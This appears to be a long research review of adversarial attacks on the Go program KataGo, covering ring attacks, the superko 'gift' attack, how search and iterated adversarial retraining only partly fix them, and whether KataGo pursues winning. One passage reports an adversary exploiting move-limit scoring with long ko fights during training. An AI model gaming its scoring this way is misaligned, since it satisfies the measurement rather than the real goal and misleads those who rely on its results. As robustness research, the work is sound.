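Other studies show what Go networks represent in ordinary positions. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) trained simple classifiers to read information from the activations of two policy networks. Patterns of stones were mostly present in the early layers, while the terms that players use in written comments were easiest to read from the later ones. A successful classifier shows that information about a concept is present, but the network might not use it, or might represent it correctly only in common positions. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023)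 measured how combinations of stones affected a value network's output. Some results matched professional players' understanding, but others puzzled them, such as two similar groups of three stones that the network treated as favouring opposite sides.

Recent work has turned to other questions. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examined an eight-layer chess network and found that the parts responsible for knight forks lay deeper at higher playing levels. One advantage of chess is that strong engines can check every position. The 2025 study of life-and-death problems works on programs that prove whether a group lives by searching the necessary moves. This avoids relying on a network's estimate but does not explain the estimate.

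Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a more general theory that may be an alternative to Wu's. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, they argue that networks are easy to fool because they store more features than they have neurons. The features have to share neurons, so each one disturbs others. These disturbances are normally small, but an attacker can make them add up by activating many features at once. When Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of sharing in toy networks, they found that networks with more sharing were generally easier to fool. Their evidence from an image network was only indirect.

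The theory is less convincing for rings. It predicts attacks that look like noise, because the disturbed features need not be related, but the ring attack uses a shape that people can recognise and reproduce. A participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* similarly contrasted KataGo with image networks, noting that each known attack on KataGo fell into a clear conceptual category. Interference between features could still make the error worse, but it doesn't explain why closing the ring matters so much.

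### Did KataGo miss a natural concept?

The post that questioned Wu's explanation also started a debate about the natural abstraction hypothesis. In the strong form that one commenter described, any system learning about a given subject will arrive at certain concepts. Liberties seem an ideal candidate for such a concept because Go has simple rules and few basic concepts, liberties decide every capture, and KataGo had millions of games to learn from. The commenter considered KataGo's failure serious evidence against the hypothesis, because the network had apparently learned something close to the concept of liberties that an opponent could distinguish from the actual concept.

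Wu replied that a network could learn either of two simple concepts, the size of the set of empty points next to a group or the sum it gets by passing counts along the stones. The set is more elegant mathematically, but the sum is easier to compute because the network doesn't have to remember which stones and points it has already included. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore a graph and forget to mark where it has been, so that it works on trees but fails on loops. Since the choice between the two methods almost never matters in ordinary games, a small difference in how easily a network learns them could decide which one it adopts.

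If Wu is right, KataGo converged on a simple concept, but one that was natural for its architecture and training data. This is consistent with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which a concept is natural only relative to a particular learner. Two systems could then agree on almost every example while using different concepts. Another commenter accepted that the strong version was now less plausible but thought KataGo had almost learned the natural concept, and expected training for robustness to bring it closer.

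A third commenter drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same failure. The adversary had found a regularity in KataGo's errors, much as KataGo had found regularities in Go. People can describe this regularity in a sentence and use it against other programs, so the flaw looks like a natural abstraction. This is some evidence that different learners can find the same concepts, though it concerns the structure of KataGo's mistakes more than that of the game.

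KataGo lacks a reliable way to judge whether a group that connects back to itself can survive. The debate sometimes treats "liberties" as the missing concept, but this is too narrow, because KataGo's inputs contain the correct count when a group has three liberties or fewer, and it still misjudges rings that are about to run out. This fits the description of shallow competence, since KataGo relies on the regularity that large groups rarely form rings. But its competence is not shallow throughout, as it correctly evaluates a huge range of other groups, including very similar ones that stop just short of closing the loop.

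## What extra search repairs and what it leaves broken

The comparisons of edited positions tested KataGo's network without search. In a real game, KataGo also searches. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes search as a way to check whether the network's suggested moves lead to good positions. But the same network suggests the moves and evaluates most of the positions that follow, so its mistakes can also distort the check.

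### How the search chooses what to examine

On its own turns, KataGo's search uses the same rule as the adversary's. The rule is known as PUCT, short for "Predictive Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees" in Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, a guide from an open-source chess project. From position $x$, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c \mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

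As before, $\bar V$ is an average value, $S$ counts visits, and the constant $\alpha$ sets how much the search explores. Values here range from $-1$ for a certain loss to $+1$ for a certain win. A move's prior, $\hat\pi(c \mid x)$, is the probability the policy head gives it.

The second term, a bonus for neglected moves, grows with the total number of visits, so the search eventually tries every legal move. Unlimited search would therefore play perfectly. But the bonus is also proportional to the prior, so the search may take a long time to try a move that the policy head gives a very low probability.

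A move with no visits has no average yet. KataGo gives it a starting value slightly below that of the current position:

$$\bar V(c) = \bar V(x) - \beta\sqrt{\sum_{c'}\hat\pi(c' \mid x)},$$

where the sum covers the moves already tried and $\beta$ is another constant.

Suppose KataGo has only two moves. Playing elsewhere loses the ring, and defending the ring saves it and wins the game. The network wrongly values playing elsewhere at 0.98, equivalent to a 99 per cent chance of winning. It values the defence at 0.88, because the ring already looks safe and defending it seems to waste a turn. The defence has a prior of 0.1 per cent. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, which match base settings that Tseng and colleagues list for KataGo, the rule divides the visits as follows.

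| What the network gets wrong | First visit to the saving move | Its visits out of 1 million | Its visits out of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value and prior | After about 12,000 visits | 9 | 31 |
| Value only (saving move's prior is 30%) | Almost at once | About 3,000 | About 9,500 |
| Prior only (losing move's value is −0.9) | After about 12,000 visits | About 988,000 | About 9,988,000 |

If only the prior is wrong, the search recovers soon after it first tries the saving move. If the value is wrong too, the saving move gets only 31 of ten million visits. KataGo's full search makes other adjustments, such as increasing exploration as visits accumulate, so the real numbers would differ.

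In the first two rows, KataGo will keep choosing the losing move until its search follows the attacker's moves far enough to reach the capture. The network's error makes the capture harder to find. If the network rates the ring as safe after each of the attacker's moves, those moves don't appear to hurt KataGo, so the search gives them few visits. Suppose each correct move in the capturing sequence gets a tenth of the visits available at that point. A six-move sequence then gets one visit in a million, and an eight-move sequence gets one in a hundred million.

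The search had to look only one pass ahead to expose the passing attack, but it has to look almost as far as the capture to expose the attack that uses rings.

Wu reports that training KataGo on extra ring positions dramatically changed the predictions of both its policy and value heads, so both seem to have been wrong about rings before.

### Win rates against deeper search

Wang and colleagues tested the fully trained cyclic adversary against the original network with increasing amounts of search.

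| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

For ordinary games, they estimate that this network becomes superhuman at about 128 visits, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that two later networks are already superhuman at 64. At ten million visits, KataGo used nearly 80,000 times as much search as the original network needs to surpass the best humans, and it still lost most of its games. Each move at that setting takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

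More search helps, but the last two rows show only roughly how much. With 50 games each, the adversary's true win rate could plausibly be from 69 to 91 per cent at one million visits and from 58 to 84 per cent at ten million. An appendix to the same paper gives the win rate at ten million visits as 76.7 per cent. To finish the ten-million-visit games in a reasonable time, KataGo ran 1,024 search threads at once, compared with 10 in the one-million-visit games. More threads tend to weaken play at a given number of visits, so the adversary might have won less often against a slower, single-threaded search.

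The games at ten million visits were as one-sided as those at 4,096. *Adversarial policies in Go* shows eight of them. The adversary won six, by 89.5 to 167.5 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

Tseng and colleagues propose comparing how quickly extra search improves a program's results against an adversary with how quickly it improves them against a copy of the program whose search is fixed. A rough comparison is possible with figures from Wang and colleagues, who estimate that an older KataGo network gains 834 Elo points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, or about 150 points each time the search doubles. Reducing the adversary's win rate from 97.3 to 72 per cent is equivalent to a gain of about 460 points, but it took more than 11 doublings, or about 40 points per doubling. Each doubling of search therefore seems to help KataGo about a quarter as much against the adversary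 as in ordinary play, although the two estimates use different networks and the thread counts also varied.

### Searching lost positions again

Win rates don't show whether search improves KataGo's judgment of rings or helps it in some other way. Wang and colleagues therefore took ten games that KataGo, with 1,600 visits per move, had lost to an older version of the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. A Go expert on the team found the last position in each game where KataGo could still have won. The expert chose positions with clear right and wrong moves, because in many others KataGo could make a threat that only postponed the decision. The researchers then gave KataGo more search and recorded which move it ranked first.

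| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

In eight of the ten positions, KataGo switched to a winning move by 500,000 visits, as one would expect from a program that chooses moves by their expected chance of winning and had misjudged the position. In one position, however, it found a winning move at 50,000 visits and went back to an inconclusive one at 100,000.

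The fully trained adversary sets traps that are harder to find. The researchers compared 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits with 25 of the older adversary's wins at the lower search setting. In each game, they counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the adversary could capture the ring. The average was 8.36 moves for the fully trained adversary and 6.36 for the older one. If the true averages were equal, a difference this large would arise about 1.4 per cent of the time.

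Both the adversary and KataGo's search changed between the two groups, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Selection could also explain part of the difference, because the sample includes only traps that worked and a deep search is more likely to escape the shallow ones. Wang and colleagues consider this effect small because the adversary won about three-quarters of its games. If the trap depths follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, removing the shallowest quarter would raise the average by only a little over one move. Selection could explain a good part of the two-move gap, but not all of it. The rest fits the expert's account of training, in which the adversary learned to delay the capture as its victims searched more.

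In six of the older adversary's 25 wins, the capture came three moves after KataGo's decisive mistake. None of the fully trained adversary's traps was shorter than five moves. When the researchers retested the six short traps, KataGo solved none of them at 5,000 visits, two at 50,000 and five at 500,000. It still misplayed the last one at a million visits but found the right move at 2.5 million. With about 200 legal moves per turn, there are around eight million sequences of three moves, so on the hardest of these traps KataGo's search was not much more efficient than trying every sequence.

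### One billion visits

Wang and colleagues then took five positions from randomly chosen games that the adversary had won against KataGo at one million visits. Each position was again KataGo's last chance to win. With one billion visits per position, about 100 times as many as programs typically use in computer tournaments, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

These positions show that even a billion-visit search, which is far too slow for practical play, can miss a way to save the ring. They don't show how often such a search would fail in general, because a million-visit search had already failed on them. KataGo did better on the earlier positions, solving most of them by 500,000 visits, because they came from an adversary that had not yet learned to set traps that a deep search would miss.

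### Better judgment or fewer rings

Wang and colleagues name three other reasons why an adversary might win less often against deeper search. As KataGo searches more, the adversary predicts its moves less accurately, and KataGo's play becomes less like the play the adversary trained against. Finally, a program that searches more might form fewer rings. They compare this to a person who dislikes mushrooms and so rarely eats a poisonous one, but is no better at recognising them.

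The tests on fixed positions avoid all three problems because the ring is already on the board and the adversary plays no part, so KataGo's improvement there must come from the search. The three problems could still affect the win rates in full games.

In the 50 games at one million visits, KataGo forming fewer rings cannot explain most of the adversary's losses. The adversary lost nine games, but in five of them it had already trapped a ring and reached a winning position before making a mistake that let KataGo escape. The absence of a ring could therefore explain at most four of the losses.

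Inaccurate predictions mattered more. The researchers returned to the five positions where the adversary had blundered and let it simulate KataGo's search instead of relying on the policy head. It found the correct move in all five, though it needed anywhere from 10 to 100,000 visits of simulated search. If it had gone on to win all five games, its win rate would have been 92 per cent instead of 82. Some of KataGo's apparent gain from search therefore came from the adversary's failure to predict its moves, and a better attacker's win rate might fall less as KataGo searches more.

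### Search failures without rings

Extra search can also fail when there is no ring. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, tested the program on endgame puzzles that another program can solve exactly. They started with 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go. White can win each one by half a point with perfect play. A strong KataGo network found a correct move 58 per cent of the time without search and 74 per cent with 100 visits. As the search increased to 102,400 visits, the success rate rose and then fell.

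One problem has a single winning move. The search rated it as more promising for a while, then less so, and after 25,600 visits gave almost all further visits to a losing move. In a modified version of another problem, KataGo chose a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one with a longer search. Its estimates for the winning and losing moves were too similar for the search to tell them apart reliably.

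These puzzles are much harder for people than saving a ring, and an error of half a point can decide them, so they are not evidence of the same weakness. They do show that more search does not always correct a poor evaluation and can even replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Go collection from the early 1700s, is another famous example. It contains a string of more than a dozen stones that the opponent could capture on the next move, but capturing them at the wrong time loses a larger fight. Such positions almost never occur in ordinary games, and in the Go Magic interview Wu calls a normally trained program "basically hopeless" at this one. Wu made progress by training a network on games that started from the problem. About halfway through a week of training, it began to find promising moves that Wu had not seen in earlier analyses.

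## Retraining and redesign: why later defenses only partly worked

KataGo's main defence against ring attacks is to train on games that start from chosen positions, as Wu did for problem 120. Tseng and colleagues tried two other defences, training KataGo against a series of adversaries and building a program with a different kind of network.

Each defence also tests what a network can learn about rings, which are groups that connect back to themselves. A network that has learned a correct way to judge them should handle unfamiliar sizes and shapes. If it has only learned to recognise particular dangerous positions, an attacker should be able to beat it again by changing the ring's shape.

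### Ring positions in KataGo's own training

In December 2022, KataGo's main training run began to include self-play games that started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's strategy. Tseng and colleagues put the share of such games at 0.08 per cent. Go players online then found other ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo misjudged, and as its developers added those, the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

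The original adversary gradually stopped winning. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, the KataGo network from May 2023, playing without search, beat it in 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games. But each time the researchers fine-tuned an adversary against a newer network, the adversary found rings that worked against that network.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
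|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before any ring training | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original | 1 (no search) | 6% |
| May 2023 | Fine-tuned against this network | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | The same | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Fine-tuned against 2023 networks | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | The adversary that beat the December 2023 network | 4,096 | 3% |
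| May 2024 | Fine-tuned against this network | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | The same | 65,536 | 56% |

The figure for 100,000 visits comes from only 40 games.

The rings changed from one adversary to the next. Against the May 2023 network, the ring moved from a corner of the board to the middle of one side. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network almost always built the same shape inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training against rings had left fewer weaknesses to exploit, so the adversary had to specialise. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this adversary's games to the training data, and the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 per cent. The next adversary made a larger, oblong ring and beat the retrained network.

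The adversaries also improved, so the table does not show that KataGo became easier to beat. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network won 35 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27 per cent for the one trained against networks from that period. But new attacks did not come to require more computation either. Fine-tuning took about 1,100 days on one V100 graphics processor for each of the first two attacks and 293 days for the third. Including the computation for the earlier adversaries they started from, these attacks took 13, 13 and 9 per cent of the computation that went into the networks they beat, compared with 10 per cent for the original attack.

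These results suggest that KataGo learned to handle many rings without learning a method that works for all of them. The errors it still makes are easy for people to avoid. Tseng and colleagues say a human could save any of these rings by capturing the adversary's group inside it, which has few liberties and cannot escape, and that an amateur would get this right virtually every time.

### The gift attack

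Another adversary beat the December 2023 network without using rings. It started from an early version of the cyclic adversary that had not yet learned to build them. Its training used 6 per cent of KataGo's computation, after which it won 91 per cent of games against KataGo at 512 visits.

Before the adversary found this weakness, it used long ko fights to drag games out to the move limit, where the training program scored the board as it stood. An unfinished position can score as a win for a player who would lose if the game continued. At one point, 59 per cent of training games ended this way. The researchers stopped this by counting such games as worse than an ordinary loss.

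The attack it eventually learned depends on superko, the ban on repeating an earlier board position. It works as follows:

1. KataGo has a single stone beside one of the adversary's dead groups. It adds a second stone next to it, which gains nothing.
2. The adversary plays one stone and captures both.
3. KataGo would now like to capture that one stone. This would restore the board to how it looked before step 1, so the rule forbids it.
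4. The adversary uses its next turn to secure an eye there, and its dead group comes alive.

Some rule sets forbid repeating a board position only when the same player is to move. KataGo could recapture under those rules, because it was KataGo's turn before step 1 and would be the adversary's turn after the recapture.

Tseng and colleagues find the mistake strange because KataGo trained with superko and has an input that marks moves the rule forbids. But the recapture only becomes illegal after KataGo has given the stones away, so KataGo has to predict the problem two moves ahead without help from that input. Still, giving the stones away would be pointless if the recapture were legal.

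Wu examined the network's raw outputs in these positions and found that its predictions did not change when the superko rule did. Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised. The choice of superko rule almost never affects which move is best, and similar shapes occur fairly often in real games, where they are harmless because the moves come in a different order. The network may have learned that the shape is safe without learning the exception. Wu gives a similar account of rings, where a method that is right in nearly every ordinary game fails in a rare case. Wu also found that older KataGo networks misjudge these positions, so ring training probably did not create the weakness.

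The gift attack is easier to stop than a ring attack. The damage comes only two or three moves after the mistake, so a deeper search usually finds it. Training also helped. After KataGo's developers added positions from these games to the training data, the adversary lost all 200 of its games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

### Human attacks on the defended networks

Pelrine, who had beaten earlier versions of KataGo by hand, learned all three attacks that Tseng and colleagues had developed against the 2023 and 2024 networks. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes one win with each attack, all against the December 2023 network.

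| Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | 1 (no search) | Some before the win, and several more at 256 and 512 visits |
| Ring with a fixed inner shape | 512 | More than 20 |
| Large ring | 4,096 | 2 |

In the failed gift attempts at 256 and 512 visits, Pelrine set up the right shapes but KataGo never offered the stones. The researchers think the values of moves all over the board have to be balanced so that KataGo favors the gift without searching the area closely. Pelrine also had to play very solidly, because if KataGo can make a threat elsewhere that its opponent must answer, the exchange changes the board and superko no longer forbids the recapture.

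The fixed-shape ring attack was the hardest to carry out. In several attempts, Pelrine built and surrounded the ring, but KataGo saved it in time. In the successful attempt, Pelrine made an additional threat at the critical moment, playing a move that threatened to cut off a string of stones attached to the ring and also filled one of the ring's liberties. Connecting the string would have lost the whole ring. KataGo let Pelrine capture the string instead, but then played elsewhere when it could still have saved the ring and kept a considerable lead.

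Ring training had clearly made KataGo harder for a person to beat. Pelrine had earlier won 14 of 15 games against a customised KataGo, and now needed more than 20 attempts to win once. But the large ring worked on the third attempt, with KataGo searching eight times as much. This win and Pelrine's earlier ones suggest that the network still misjudged a fairly broad range of large rings. Pelrine's wins do not show whether the May 2024 network misjudges them too.

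### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues then tried more intensive retraining. They began with the June 2022 network and the adversary that had beaten it. In each round, they trained the network until its win rate against the latest adversary levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved network. They repeated this nine times.

During the defence phases, the network played 18 per cent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. That share was far larger than the share of ring games in KataGo's main run, because the researchers were more willing to give up some ordinary strength. Playing a live adversary also meant nobody had to write ring positions by hand.

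The network quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95 per cent of the time at 256 visits, but it rarely reached 100 per cent and often lost without search. With at least 16 visits, it also usually beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, whose games were still in its training data.

Each new adversary again attacked a ring, with changes mainly to the group inside it:

- In round 1, the adversary used a small living group.
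- In round 2, it used a very large one.
- In rounds 4 to 6, it marked out its own territory first and let the network invade and cut off a small group.
- In rounds 7 and 8, it built ko fights into the inner group.
- In round 9, it settled on a compact diamond of four stones.

A person who could defend against one of these attacks could almost certainly defend against the others, but the network had to learn each version separately, as one would expect if it was learning particular kinds of ring instead of a general method.

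The researchers tested the final network against the round 9 adversary, which the network had never trained against. They also trained two new adversaries that had no access to the networks from earlier rounds.

| Adversary | Final network's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Round 9 | 4,096 | 59% |
| Round 9 | 65,536 | 42% |
| New, started from a version that did not use rings | 512 | 81% |
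| The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| New, started from the original cyclic adversary | 512 | 91% |
| The same | 4,096 | 5% |

The round 9 adversary had trained against this network only at up to 512 visits, yet it won 42 per cent of games when the network searched 128 times as much. However, the attack required a lot of computation. Training the adversary, including all the earlier rounds, took 26 per cent as much computation as producing the final network, which included training the adversaries from the first eight rounds.

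The adversary that started without rings still learned an unusual way to create them. *Iterated adversarial training* describes how it gets the network to form bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a narrow gap. These joints are normally strong, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can connect by playing at the other. The adversary lets the network link its stones into a large ring with these joints, surrounds the ring, and threatens to cut a joint. The network connects, which uses up one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring on its next move. The adversary often leaves many of its own stones open to capture, so the network could have saved the ring by taking some of them.

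The other new adversary starts the game by passing several times. The researchers are not sure why this helps. When the network plays White, it could pass in reply and win on the extra points White gets for moving second, but one of KataGo's default settings prevents this. Changing the setting defeats that version of the attack, although the researchers expect the adversary would have found another with further training.

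Both new adversaries won far less often at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds did make it harder to find new attacks that work against deep search. Tseng and colleagues do not conclude that deep search makes the network safe, because an adversary's progress in training is hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for several hundred processor-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked against deeper search. The round 9 adversary's wins also show that such weaknesses remain.

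Stopping a known attack took far less computing than developing one. The nine defence phases took 282 processor-days in total, compared with 5,114 for the attack phases. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, if researchers could generate the attacks with less computing. The method may also be able to do more than these nine rounds showed. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the adversary won relatively few games once the network used 16 visits or more, and the researchers doubt that training against such weak attacks taught the network much.

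The final network was also weaker at ordinary Go. When both used 4,096 visits, the original June 2022 network won 66 per cent of games against it, a difference of about 115 Elo points. The retrained runner in You Shall Not Pass had a similar problem. It is unclear how much of the Go network's lost strength came from learning about rings, because the researchers had also simplified KataGo's training, for example by using a single set of rules and no handicap games.

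### A transformer in place of convolutions

Under Wu's liberty-counting hypothesis, the weakness comes partly from convolutional layers, which pass information only between nearby points. Tseng and colleagues tested this by building a program around a vision transformer, a network in which every layer can combine information from any two parts of the board. The network divides the board into squares of four points and processes them through 16 layers. They kept KataGo's inputs and outputs and trained the program only on its own self-play games, so it could not copy an existing convolutional program's judgment.

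It was weaker than KataGo given the same amount of computation, but the researchers estimate its rating at 3,877 with 32,768 visits, comparable to the best professionals. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

The original cyclic adversary, without further training, won 2.5 per cent of games against the program at 512 visits. A fine-tuned version won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. *Vision transformer* shows that Pelrine also beat the program with a ring at 65,536 visits. The program misjudges rings even on 11 by 11 boards, where information has less distance to travel.

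The weakness therefore does not require convolutions. This rules out the strongest version of Wu's explanation but not the idea of repeated counting, because a transformer could also learn to pass counts from stone to stone, even though its design does not force it to. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer would judge rings correctly.

The 78 per cent figure is weaker evidence than the results against KataGo that an attack needs little computation. The transformer had much less training than KataGo, and training the adversary took 4.7 times as much computation in total as training the transformer. Most of that went into the earlier attack on KataGo, and the fine-tuning alone took less computation than training the transformer. The original adversary's few wins and Pelrine's game are better evidence that the two programs share a weakness, because neither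 attack involved training an adversary against the transformer.

Convolutions are not the sole cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more generally. They suggest that an agent that only plays copies of itself may explore too little and settle on a way of judging groups that fails for rings. One of the professional games offers some support for blaming the training. The transformer lost to Ryan Li after falling behind in the Flying Dagger, an opening that earlier self-play programs had also mishandled. It had not trained on the hand-made positions that fixed this in KataGo, and it won a rematch in which Li agreed to avoid the opening. The same flaw thus seems to have reappeared in a different kind of network, although this is only one game.

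A later experiment suggests that self-play is not necessary either. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two small networks on a million games between strong human players. One used only convolutional blocks, and the other alternated them with transformer blocks. Each network then played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained rings. The adversary succeeded in 70 per cent of games against the convolutional network and 24 per cent against the mixed one. The conference paper gives no visit count for these games.

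The convolutional network was trained on human games, yet it usually failed to save its rings. Large rings are rarely in danger in either human or self-play games, so a shortage of such examples explains the failure better than anything peculiar to self-play. The comparison is imperfect, because these networks were far weaker than KataGo and may have lost some games for other reasons.

The mixed network's better results also suggest that architecture affects how badly a program misjudges rings. But Ju and colleagues report another figure that makes the improvement look more modest. They had each network predict who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game, from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and measured the average squared error:

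$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat o_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $o_i$ is the true owner and $\hat o_i$ is the prediction. A confident wrong answer scores 4, and a network that always predicted 0, expressing no opinion, would score 1. The convolutional network scored 2.58, so it was usually wrong. The mixed network scored 1.07, slightly worse than having no opinion. Ju and colleagues also did not train a new adversary against it. The transformer built by Tseng and colleagues lost only 2.5 per cent of games to the original adversary before it faced one trained to beat it.

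### One missing feature or many separate errors

Tseng and colleagues interpret their results as the networks' failure to represent cyclic shapes, a feature that amateurs learn easily. Adversarial training gave the networks many games decided by cyclic shapes, but they still did not learn to use the feature reliably. On this view, the different rings are small variations on a single concept the networks haven't learned.

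Wu puts more weight on the variety of ring fights, and warns against reading much into the version that any one adversary uses. A ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside can be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may also be racing to capture a group outside it, and each group can have a different number of liberties or be involved in a ko. Together these features produce an enormous number of situations. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, and some are difficult even for professionals, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to judge them well. Rings are rare in self-play, and the network applies too little of what it has learned from ordinary races to them. An adversary finds one or two of the resulting errors, more or less by chance, and its training does little to push it toward others once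 it is winning.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu explains why KataGo can become nearly immune to one adversary and then lose to the next. He says it now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, but he calls the underlying problem unsolved because some combination of features can still make it fail. Rare shapes also cause trouble for more specialised programs. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* found that its solver, whose network had trained only on problems about whether groups live or die, misjudged the value of rare patterns.

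The variety of ring fights cannot be the whole explanation, because people face the same variety and find these positions easy. Someone who understands that a ring's liberties count like any other group's can apply what they already know about capturing races. Wu acknowledges that people often grasp the idea after a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of nearly every variation.

The two accounts are therefore compatible. The networks seem to lack a general way to apply their knowledge of ordinary groups to rings, so they have to learn each kind of ring from its own examples. The accounts differ more in the remedies they suggest. If the networks lack one feature, a better architecture or training method might supply it all at once. If they need examples of every combination, retraining will make errors rarer, but an adversary may always find one that remains.

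Attacks alone cannot show how broadly a network has learned to judge rings, because an adversary searches for the worst case and its success does not show how many other rings the network misjudges. A more informative experiment would train a network on some kinds of ring, such as those with small groups inside, and then measure its errors on randomly chosen rings of other kinds. If errors fell about as much on the unfamiliar rings as on the familiar ones, the network would have learned something general.

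### KataGo since May 2024

The May 2024 network is the most recent version of KataGo with a published result against an adversary trained to beat it. It was not the strongest even then, because the KataGo project began releasing larger networks that month. Tseng and colleagues did not attack those, because adapting their software would have taken considerable work.

In March 2026, KataGo's training site released a strong network that an outside contributor had trained mostly on KataGo's public data with a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights. An even larger network followed in April, and KataGo began using it for self-play. The site's notes on these networks do not mention rings. Its ratings do not measure the weakness either, because they come only from games between KataGo networks, none of which plays like an adversary.

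KataGo has also adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* (2026), an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights at about the same speed. If KataGo trained these networks on data from its main run, they combine a transformer with several years of training on ring positions, two defences that Tseng and colleagues tested only separately. Nobody appears to have published a test of this combination against a newly trained adversary.

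## Can an agent misjudge a whole class of positions and still be trying to win?

KataGo loses rings of stones that a beginner could save, even when it searches a million positions per move. It may be trying to win and be wrong about rings, or it may never have been trying to win in any strong sense and only have a large collection of habits that usually lead to wins. The answer depends partly on where in the program one looks for the goal.

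### Where the objective is

An objective of winning could be in the training signal, in the search code or in the network's weights.

KataGo's training signal rewards accurate predictions and does not directly reward winning. The network receives almost no penalty for a defeat that its value head predicted, but a large one for an unexpected win. Training favors winning indirectly, through the search that chooses the moves and, in Wu's main run, through the test games that a new network had to win.

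The search code does contain an explicit objective, though it isn't purely winning. If $x$ is the final score difference from KataGo's side, Wu has the search maximise the expected value of

$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c\,f\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right), \qquad f(y) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(y).$$

The first term is $+1$ for a win and $-1$ for a loss. The second rewards a better score. The width of the board is $b$, and $x_0$ is the score difference that the network expects when the search begins. The constant $c$ sets how much the score matters, and Wu set it to 0.5 for the first two days of the main run and 0.4 after that. The function $f$ flattens out in both directions, so an enormous lead is worth little more than a large one. Wu added this term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with handicaps.

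A program with this objective will sometimes accept a lower chance of winning in exchange for more points. With $c = 0.4$ on a full-sized board, a certain gain of ten points adds about 0.12 to the objective, as much as a 6-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning. This might make KataGo less likely to use a move to protect a group that it already evaluates as safe.

The score term in KataGo's objective cannot explain why KataGo gives up a ring of stones that it could save. The objective values a win 2 higher than a loss, and the score term can offset at most 0.8 of that. KataGo also loses far more points with the ring than it gains elsewhere, so the win term and the score term both favour saving it. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo misjudge rings too, even though they follow AlphaZero in maximising only the chance of winning.

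The network's weights might also contain an objective, but nobody has found one there. When KataGo plays without search, it takes its moves from the policy head, and no other part of the program compares their outcomes. The policy head learned to imitate searches that did compare outcomes. It might do this through some internal version of looking ahead or through a vast number of associations between shapes and moves, and its play in ordinary games would look much the same either way.

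The passing attack shows that what KataGo's network rates as a win can differ from what the code scores as one. The network rated a lost position as won, and a little search was enough to correct the error because the search code applies the actual rules.

The simulated robots have no search code. Training rewarded them for winning, but during a match the runner's network turns observations directly into movements, without a separate procedure to predict where those movements will lead. If the runner has the goal of reaching the line, that goal must be in its weights. An explanation that works for KataGo with search may therefore not work for the runner, or for KataGo without search.

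### Maximising a wrong estimate

Suppose KataGo has to choose between saving a ring and playing elsewhere. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Move | True chance of winning | KataGo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Save the ring | 98% | 97% |
| Play elsewhere | 2% | 99% |

If KataGo chooses the move with the higher estimate, it plays elsewhere and almost certainly loses. It follows the same rule it uses to win ordinary games, but one wrong estimate leads it to a disastrous move.

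Playing elsewhere does not by itself show that a program misjudged the two moves while trying to win, because a program that judged both correctly and was trying to lose would do the same. The two programs would behave differently when their estimates changed.

| Program's aim | Choice with the wrong estimates | Choice with the true chances |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Play elsewhere | Save the ring |
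| To lose | Save the ring | Play elsewhere |

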